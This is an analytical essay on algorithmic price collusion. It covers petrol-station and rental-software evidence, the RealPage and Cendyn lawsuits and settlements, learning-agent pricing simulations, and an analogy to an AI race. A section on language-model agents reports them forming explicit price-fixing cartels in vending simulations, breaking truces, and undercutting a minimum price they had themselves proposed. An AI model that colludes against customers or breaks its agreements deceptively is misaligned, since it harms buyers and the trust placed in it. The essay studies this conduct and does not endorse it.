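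The finding of joint pricing also has weaknesses. The test only picks the better of two models, and both could be wrong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooling information can change prices even when nobody colludes. RealPage's purchase of LRO could have provided a further test. If landlords were coordinating through the software, putting both products' users under one vendor should have raised rents most where each product already had many users. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant effect. That could mean there was no coordination to extend, but RealPage also kept the two systems separate, and the data end two years after the purchase.

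Users of YieldStar appeared to coordinate with each other, as did users of LRO, but there was no coordination between the two groups, even though they competed for the same tenants. This suggests that the shared vendor was responsible, since independent programs that had learned to reciprocate might have produced some coordination between the groups too. But the yearly data are too coarse to show how either program reacted to a particular rival's rent.

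### Did the petrol stations learn to reciprocate?

The German study comes closest to observing reciprocity because it records reactions within minutes. Assad and colleagues measured how often a station answered a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes. In two-station markets where both stations had adopted algorithms, that probability rose by about 6 percentage points in the first six months, 8 in the next six and 23 after a year. The stations did not become quicker to follow price increases.

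Undercutting also declined. In markets where neither station had adopted an algorithm, the station that usually charged more was the cheaper one on about 10 per cent of days. Where both had adopted one, such days had almost disappeared after a year. When a rival responds within five minutes, a station gains almost nothing by cutting its price, even if no prolonged price war follows.

However, Assad and colleagues used reaction time to help decide which stations had adopted algorithms, so some increase in quick responses was built into the comparison. That doesn't explain why the stations became quicker to follow price cuts but not increases, or why quick responses kept becoming more common. A simple instruction to match every cut could explain the first pattern, but learning fits the gradual change better. Assad and colleagues also note that if the programs had merely failed to learn to compete,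 margins should have started high and later fallen. But programs can also learn to charge high prices that a rival could profitably undercut, as the audit of simulated sellers in the previous section showed.

People, rather than the software, may have done some of the learning. Byrne and de Roos documented an Australian petrol market, led by BP, where stations came to raise prices together every Thursday and then cut them by 2 cents a litre a day. Retail margins there were 75 per cent higher in 2010–2015 than in 2001–2009. German station owners could likewise have adjusted their software's settings as they saw how rivals responded. According to Clark and Ershov, vendors say that most customers let the programs run without intervening, but this cannot be confirmed from the price data.

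The programs also may not have been independent. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Two stations using it might have coordinated through their vendor, as the apartment buildings appear to have done. Assad and colleagues could not tell which pairs of stations shared a vendor.

The German evidence is therefore consistent with learned reciprocity but cannot establish it, and the other field studies offer even less support. A stronger test would need minute-by-minute prices from rivals known to use different software, preferably with some price cuts made at random. Researchers could then see whether the rival's response made price cuts unprofitable, including for a seller that kept its price low for more than one round.

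## What courts, enforcers and legislators have treated as collusion

American law on price-fixing punishes agreements rather than high prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits contracts and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree on their prices violate it whether or not the agreement works. But if each keeps its price up only because it expects the others to match any cut, customers may pay just as much without anyone breaking that law.

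In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), a case about hotel prices, the Ninth Circuit explained that firms may watch their competitors and respond to what they see, even if their prices end up moving together. Economists would call some of this tacit collusion, but judges use "tacit" for an unstated agreement, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act does cover.

An honest adviser can therefore tell a firm not to undercut its rival because that could start a price war, and the rival's adviser can give the same advice, without either firm violating Section 1. Two petrol stations whose separate programs match each other's price cuts within minutes would not violate it either, unless someone could show that their owners had agreed to do this.

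Plaintiffs have concentrated on competitors that use the same pricing software. They describe the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes. A contract between one customer and the vendor is usually lawful, so plaintiffs must also show an agreement among the competitors to set prices through the vendor, known as the rim. Courts can infer this agreement from circumstantial evidence, such as prices that move together combined with behaviour that would make little sense for a firm acting alone.

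### Landlords who used RealPage

In *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners*, Kully and Kadoura (2026) date the first lawsuit alleging collusion by algorithm to October 2022, when renters sued RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. Within months, similar suits named about 50 of the largest owners and operators. The renters alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and occupancy, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors.

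In 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss claims that landlords had used RealPage to fix rents. The judge thought the most persuasive sign of an agreement was that each landlord handed over its own data "knowing that RealPage would require the same from its horizontal competitors". The court did not find that anyone had fixed rents, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation.

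The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. Most of what followed was settlements.

| Date | Who settled | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Greystar, with nine states | $7 million, and no use of software that recommends rents from competitors' sensitive data |
| 21 November 2025 | 26 property managers, with renters | $141.8 million, including $50 million from Greystar |
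| 24 November 2025 | RealPage, with the Justice Department | Limits on data and a court-appointed monitor, but no payment |
| 23 December 2025 | LivCor, a landlord, with the Justice Department | Similar to RealPage's |
| 6 July 2026 | Willow Bridge, a property manager, with the Justice Department | No use of pricing software that relies on other firms' non-public data |

Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up* reports that none of Greystar, RealPage or the 26 managers admitted liability. On 15 October 2026 the Tennessee court gave final approval to the managers' settlement and to a second settlement of about $218 million. The Swedish report *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell*, from Realtid, says the 41 companies involved will pay $359.9 million in total and deny breaking the law.

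These sums are weak evidence of whether the landlords colluded, because antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A landlord accused of causing $100 million in losses would risk $300 million at trial, and even a 5 per cent chance of losing would make a $15 million settlement worth considering.

RealPage's settlement is a consent decree, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiated. RealPage may not market algorithms that use competitors' sensitive data if the data are less than a year old or relate to active leases. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that RealPage also may not report rental prices to its customers for any area smaller than a state, and that the decree includes no finding of wrongdoing. A monitor will serve for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025). A federal judge in North Carolina approved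 the decree in May 2026.

The decree's main restrictions concern non-public data. A landlord can still see a competitor's advertised rent fall and lower its own the next day, so ordinary retaliation remains possible. Slower information alone would not stop patient landlords from cooperating. If they could learn of a rent cut only from year-old data, they would still have a δ of 0.95 at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The decree would hinder a program that set the rents of competing buildings jointly more, because such a program works best with current data from all of them.

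The proposed judgment against Willow Bridge would also bar software the company owns from using other firms' non-public data, in training or in operation, and from combining data from Willow Bridge properties with different owners. Crowell, another law firm, writes that the Justice Department "found" that businesses opted into collusion by adopting a shared pricing tool, but this is the department's allegation rather than a court's finding. The department also maintains that it can prove a violation without evidence of direct contact between competitors.

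Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the renters' lawsuit as settled, but Realtid reports that it continues against RealPage and the remaining defendants. The parties have discussed a further settlement. State attorneys general asked to join those talks, and the judge refused but agreed to consider their objections to the terms. The District of Columbia is separately suing RealPage and several landlords. A judge has cancelled the 29 March 2027 jury trial date in that case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

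### Two appeals over the same hotel software

In *Gibson*, hotel guests sued Cendyn and several Las Vegas Strip hotel companies that used its pricing software. The software recommended room rates at least once a day. The hotels had adopted it one by one between 2004 and about 2014, and gave Cendyn non-public data on their prices and occupancy. But the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to recommend prices to another.

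The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software's recommendations. The trial court dismissed that claim and the guests dropped it on appeal, so the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hotels had such an agreement. It considered only a second claim, that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn had together raised prices.

On 15 August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected that claim too, because each contract left the hotel free to set its own rates. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm that several hotels hire to study what guests want. The hotels might all learn that guests would pay for a later check-out and start charging for it, but each would still want to win guests from the others. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026.

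The Ninth Circuit left open whether its analysis would have been different if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential data among them, and whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding control over its prices. The second question could matter more as firms let software set prices without a person approving them. In a related dispute over rents, a federal judge in New Jersey allowed the state's antitrust claims against RealPage and most of the landlords to proceed because the state alleges that all but one of the landlords had largely ceded their pricing decisions to RealPage (Koenig, 2026, *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims*).

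The second hotel case, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, concerns Atlantic City casino-hotels that used Cendyn's software. A trial court dismissed it in 2024, relying heavily on the reasoning of the *Gibson* trial court. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to let claims of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

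The Atlantic City plaintiffs allege that Cendyn's software analysed each hotel's current, non-public data along with its competitors'. They also allege that the hotels accepted about 90 per cent of the recommended rates, and that rates rose together while occupancy fell. They say staff needed a special override to depart from a recommendation, and that the software scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. The Third Circuit thought these claims, if true, could support a finding that the hotels had conspired to fix prices. It also stressed that using algorithms to compete is not inherently wrong, and it made no finding about how the software works. In October 2026 it refused the casinos' request to reconsider (Santoni 2026, *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*).

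Arnold & Porter thinks the two appeals can largely be reconciled because the Atlantic City plaintiffs kept the hub-and-spoke claim that the Las Vegas plaintiffs gave up. The firm also counts the 90 per cent acceptance rate as a difference, but the Ninth Circuit cited the same figure, from Cendyn's marketing, and noted that users needed permission to override a recommendation. The rate alone therefore can't explain the different results.

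The two courts did interpret rising prices differently. The Third Circuit said that, apart from collusion, "we can think of no other explanation" for the Atlantic City hotels' failure to cut rates as rooms emptied. The Ninth Circuit, which had considered a similar change in Las Vegas, saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel seeking more profit from fewer guests, as long as it acted independently.

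### Why pooled data divides the cases

Kully and Kadoura describe an emerging consensus among courts that claims can go forward if plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a vendor confidential data and that the vendor pooled the data to recommend prices. Without that allegation, courts have dismissed claims that the competitors agreed with one another. A court in Washington State let a case against Yardi, another supplier of apartment-pricing software, proceed on grounds similar to those in the RealPage case.

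Pooling matters partly because a firm acting alone would hesitate to hand over such data. Suppose hotel A has half its rooms empty tonight. If rival B finds out, it can set its own rates knowing how far A may be willing to cut. A would be more willing to reveal its vacancies if it expected B to do the same and not use the information to undercut it. That expectation is close to the agreement the plaintiffs need to prove.

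Pooled data could also help competitors enforce an agreement. The Third Circuit suggested that software lets them coordinate without speaking to one another and detect departures in real time. The lysine cartel used monthly sales figures to detect departures, but a pricing vendor with direct access to its customers' booking systems could detect them much faster.

But pooling data doesn't prove collusion. A hotel might accept the risk of exposing its data because it gets better forecasts of demand, and Calder-Wang and colleagues showed that shared information can change prices even when nobody colludes. The Third Circuit acknowledged that competitors can sometimes exchange information lawfully. It also ruled that plaintiffs don't have to explain how the software combined the data before discovery. The trial court had treated the lack of a clear allegation of pooling as a reason to dismiss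 the case, so the appeals courts may agree that pooling matters but differ over how much detail plaintiffs must supply at the start.

The courts also disagreed about timing. According to Mondaq, the *Gibson* ruling treated the hotels' gradual adoption of the software as a sign that they had not conspired. The Atlantic City hotels adopted it over 14 years, but the Third Circuit focused on their continued use of the same program while their prices moved together. A firm could join such an arrangement years after its competitors, much as a player can adopt a trigger strategy partway through a repeated game.

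### State laws

On 6 October 2025 California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to prohibit using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. The ban applies only when there is a conspiracy, so it doesn't cover two firms whose separate programs learn to match each other's prices. New York and Connecticut have also enacted laws on algorithmic pricing.

New Jersey followed in the summer of 2026 with the FAIR Act and the Fair Price Protection Act. Together they regulate algorithmic rent-setting and surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price. A firm can practise surveillance pricing without its competitors' help, so rules against it have little to do with collusion.

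### Programs that learn separately

In each of the RealPage, Yardi and Cendyn cases, competitors used the same vendor. None of the cases depends on a claim that separately developed programs learned through experience to stop undercutting each other, so even if the plaintiffs won them all, the verdicts would be weak evidence that independent algorithms can learn to cooperate.

The absence of such a case is also weak evidence that programs don't keep prices high purely by responding to each other. Their owners would not have violated Section 1 if they did, so a customer who suspected it would have little reason to sue. Lawyers look for cases they can win, so they tend to choose those involving a shared vendor, confidential data or messages between competitors.

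As with apartment rents, a vendor that set every competitor's price could keep prices high without a threat of retaliation. But if competitors can override the vendor, each gains by undercutting the others while they follow its recommendations, so prices stay high only if something stops competitors from undercutting.

The Atlantic City plaintiffs allege that each hotel followed the recommendations knowing its competitors would not lower their rates to take its customers. If so, the hotels' managers may have been reciprocating, with the software helping them coordinate. They may also have simply trusted the recommendations or found them troublesome to override. The case can now move to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Records of what happened after a hotel overrode a recommended rate could help separate these explanations, especially if they show whether competitors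 cut their rates in response.

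## Does algorithmic collusion show that cooperation survives a visible end?

Unlike the court cases, the pricing simulations involve programs that learn separately, and some readers take them as a counterexample to the worry that capable AI will push rivals into defection. Each program serves only its own firm, with no agreement and no way to propose one, yet pairs of them earn close to monopoly profits. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports that learning agents in simulated power markets also kept outcomes above the competitive level, particularly where the network ran short of capacity, though nobody had designed them to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairing a larger language model with a smaller one can strengthen collusion, because the larger model sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

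Algorithmic collusion is relevant to an AI race only if the race resembles these markets in the ways that matter, starting with the horizon. If it does, one could argue that since self-interest leads even simple software to restraint, it should lead better software there too, and AI developers and governments need not end up in mutual defection.

### Markets that close after twenty rounds

The standard simulations have no last round from which backward induction could start. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) adds one. Its two sellers are like airlines selling seats on the same flight, where anything unsold at departure is worthless. A sale lasts 20 rounds, and each seller starts with 8,800 units. In every round, the sellers see the round number and each other's last price and remaining stock, then choose among 15 prices.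 The competitive price is 1.69 and the monopoly price is 1.93. Sellers who reasoned perfectly would charge the competitive price in all 20 rounds.

Friedrich and colleagues trained 100 pairs of sellers with each of two methods, deep Q-networks (DQN) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). DQN estimates the value of each price, as in Q-learning, but with a neural network instead of a table. PPO directly adjusts how likely the seller is to charge each price.

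| | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Sales completed in training | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Average collusion index | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Index if sellers can't see the round number | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Prices during a sale | Start high and drift down | Rise, then drop near the end |

Both DQN sellers defected near the end of the sale. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the sellers had learned that late defection goes unpunished but had not reasoned backward from this to defecting in the first round. DQN sellers with unlimited stock also defected late, so limited stock can't fully explain the defection. PPO sellers did not defect late. Cooperation therefore only partly survived a visible end, and it was below the 0.85 that Calvano and colleagues found in their endless market. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the lower scores to their more complex market, so the known end may not explain the whole gap.

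The level of the index is weak evidence, because a rough calculation from the demand formula suggests that sellers who picked prices at random would score about 0.3. The order of events is more informative, since both kinds of seller first learned to compete and only later raised their prices together.

The sellers also had little to gain by undercutting in the last round. If both had charged the monopoly price until then, a seller who undercut in round 20 would earn about 22 per cent more in that round but only about 1 per cent more over the whole sale. A program that learns from noisy experience can easily miss such a small improvement. Complete unravelling would cost each seller only about a tenth of its profit, compared with two thirds in the running example.

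Longer sales produced more collusion, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to the extra opportunities for punishment. Some of the increase could arise because defection at the end takes up a smaller share of a longer sale. If sellers always defected in the last three rounds and colluded equally well before that, they would defect in 30 per cent of the rounds in a ten-round sale but only 7.5 per cent in a forty-round one.

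Hiding the round number slightly lowered the index. If a visible end was harming cooperation, hiding it should have helped. But the test was imperfect, because the sellers could still see how much stock was left and roughly judge from that how near the end was.

The threat of punishment was weak too. When Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN seller to cut its price early or midway through a sale, its rival reacted only slightly. The first seller broke even on the cut, and the rival lost about 0.2 per cent of its profit. PPO sellers seemed to punish even less, which may be why they did not defect at the end. If a seller's high prices never depended on the threat of retaliation, it has no reason to lower them when retaliation becomes impossible. But such a seller is not reciprocating, and a rival with a good adviser could exploit it.

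### Thousands of sales with the same partner

Each PPO pair played 20,000 rounds together during training, and each DQN pair a million. Playing together for that long could turn a series of short games into one long game. Suppose A and B play the ten-round version of the running example again and again. A gains 2 points by cheating in round 10, but then loses 20 points in every later match if B retaliates permanently. A therefore does better by cooperating even in round 10 if a payoff one match ahead is worth at least 1/11 of a payoff now. Two airlines that fly the same route every day are in this position, because they compete again after each flight departs.

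The simulated sellers had no such incentive. Each maximised its profit from the current sale alone and could not see what its rival had done in earlier ones. If A cheated in round 20, B might learn to charge less in later sales, but A gave those sales no weight, so that couldn't deter it. The long training instead gave each pair time to adapt to each other.

Such habits often fail with a new partner. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, when Calvano and colleagues rematched trained sellers and let them keep learning, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs needed tens of thousands more rounds to coordinate again. Eschenbaum and colleagues switched learning off before rematching, and prices fell to the competitive level on average. But when each seller could remember only its own last price, collusion carried over to new partners, so learned cooperation isn't always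 specific to one pair.

Learning programs also don't reliably reach high prices. When Friedrich and colleagues trained PPO sellers on many parallel sales at once, the sellers competed throughout the sale. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched seven standard learning methods against one another in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. One method, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20, including PPO against itself, had reached the competitive price range after ten million rounds.

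*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that high prices early in learning would be more worrying than collusion that takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn against unchanging competition. Rivals in an AI race have no comparable chance to practise, especially for the final round.

### Language models with a closing date

A language model can read the end date in its instructions instead of discovering it by trial and error, but many pricing experiments leave the date out. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), for example, four language-model sellers are told only that the game will last an unknown number of periods.

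*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) comes closer to testing this, using a game in which firms choose how much to produce. Agents that knew the number of rounds recognised that the game was repeated, but they changed their output very slowly, and their behaviour depended on a random first move. Agents that didn't know the number seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play. Hiding the end made behaviour less stable, though not necessarily less cooperative, and the effect varied greatly between models.

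*Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, has a fixed end and uses more recent models. Each model runs a vending business for one simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

The results from 2026 are mixed. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. In August, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had broken 11 truces across all its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. These models could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no collusion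 among three newer models in four games.

A fixed closing date evidently doesn't stop language models from starting to cooperate. However, the broken truces are poor evidence of unravelling, because the reports don't show how close to the last day they broke. A model that undercuts soon after making a deal may be doing so for the immediate profit. The absence of collusion in September could reflect caution about the law rather than reasoning about the end, since Opus 5 had already identified in one run that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act.

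TechRepublic describes the models' goal as making more money than the others. If only rank counts, two rivals gain nothing by raising their profits equally. The cartels were explicit agreements, so they are not examples of tacit collusion.

### Pricing compared with an AI race

| | Standard pricing simulation | Twenty-round market | AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known end | None | Round 20, visible to both sellers | Uncertain, but rivals may come to agree on a latest possible date |
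| Outright prize | None | None | Possible |
| Path of stakes | Level | Level | Probably rising, perhaps highest at the end |
| Visibility of moves | Every price, one round later | Every price and all remaining stock | Partial, with some training runs hidden for months |
| Repetitions | Often hundreds of thousands of rounds or more | 20,000 to a million rounds with one partner | A few large decisions in a single race |
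| Who optimises | A program that learns from prices it has tried | A neural network that learns in the same way | People whose advisers can assess untried moves |

The most important difference is probably that a simulated seller cannot win permanently by undercutting its rival. It faces the same rival in the next round, and that rival can still retaliate. Where one defection may win permanently, restraint can fail however patient the players are, and evidence from markets where a permanent win is impossible cannot show otherwise.

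The simulated sellers also have the advantage of seeing what their rivals do. Bichler and colleagues found that this matters even for language models, although their comparison changed several things at once. Models that set one price each round, with a full history that included their rival's prices, could keep prices high even when the cheapest seller won every customer. Prices moved towards competition when models saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically updated a range of prices. Developers who can't observe each other's training runs are closer to the second group.

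Some differences make restraint easier in a race. Unlike the programs in the standard simulations, developers and governments can negotiate, admit inspectors and fear a shared catastrophe.

The parallel with AI developers is also limited to structure. Colluding sellers benefit at their customers' expense, so competition authorities want their cooperation to fail, whereas restraint between AI developers might protect outsiders. Measures that would break up a cartel, such as hiding sellers' prices from their rivals or slowing the flow of data between them, have counterparts that could make an AI race harder to restrain.

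### Would better advice break the habit?

One side of the dispute holds that learned cooperation lasts only because the programs never find the profitable way to cheat. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso supports this, because the best plan against a trained partner earned 17.5 per cent more on average. A competent honest adviser would look for such a plan. With a known last round, it would not need to understand the rival's pricing rule, because the rival would have no later round in which to respond.

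Bichler and colleagues give some evidence that better optimisers exploit weaker ones. Their language models earned more than standard learning programs, partly by undercutting rivals that were slow to adapt. In some mixed markets, one model set a high price and another learned to sell just below it. The first sometimes cut its price briefly to win back customers. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost, but neither could count on the other not to undercut it.

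The other side replies that real firms and governments also copy what has worked, test few alternatives and rarely know how a rival would react to something new. The audit could identify the best plan only because it used each rival's complete rule. Bichler and colleagues report that standard learning programs that rely only on their own results can take 100,000 to ten million rounds to reach competitive prices. A market could disappear long before then. On this view, stable habits predict behaviour better than equilibrium proofs do, and people's continued cooperation in long laboratory experiments is further evidence of this.

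The second view persuasively explains how cooperation can last without good advice, but it doesn't show that cooperation would survive good advice. Habits can influence the advice, though. If B will keep cooperating out of habit as long as A does, A's honest adviser recommends defecting only in the last round. In the ten-round game, both players then cooperate for the first nine rounds, and B earns 27 points instead of 30.

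If the stakes double every round, the same advice cuts B's total from 3,069 points to 1,533. If the last round can also eliminate B, the nine earlier rounds of restraint may be worth little, and B's own adviser would foresee this and recommend defecting earlier. Habit is therefore a reasonable basis for restraint when the last round has small stakes, as in the twenty-round market, but a poor one when it may decide the contest.

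### An experiment that could settle it

No experiment has yet combined a visible end, honest advisers on both sides and large final stakes. A suitable one would have pairs of people play many twenty-round pricing games for real money. Neither player would have an adviser in the first group, one player would in the second, and both would in the third, where both players would know this. The advisers could be language models instructed to report truthfully which plan would earn their own player the most. Researchers would first check that advice against exact calculations, and would confirm from the transcripts that every adviser had correctly identified the last round.

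Each group would also play games with a 5 per cent chance of ending after every round, which last 20 rounds on average. Comparing the two endings would separate the effect of a visible end from any general tendency of advisers to recommend defection. Some players would keep the same partner from game to game, and others would change partners, to test whether cooperation depends on a shared history. The final round would carry an ordinary stake in some games and half the total stakes in others. In another version, a successful late defection would sometimes remove the other player from all remaining games.

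The main measure would be the round in which each pair first defects, and how it changes with practice. If that round moves towards round 1 much faster when both players have advisers, but only in games with a fixed end, cooperation would have depended on people not seeing the profitable defection. If first defections stay within the last few rounds even after players have heard and understood the advice, habits are stronger than the theory allows. The games with a large final stake or a chance of elimination would most resemble an AI race. The experiment would have to run for several weeks, as Mao and colleagues' did, to show where any unravelling stops.
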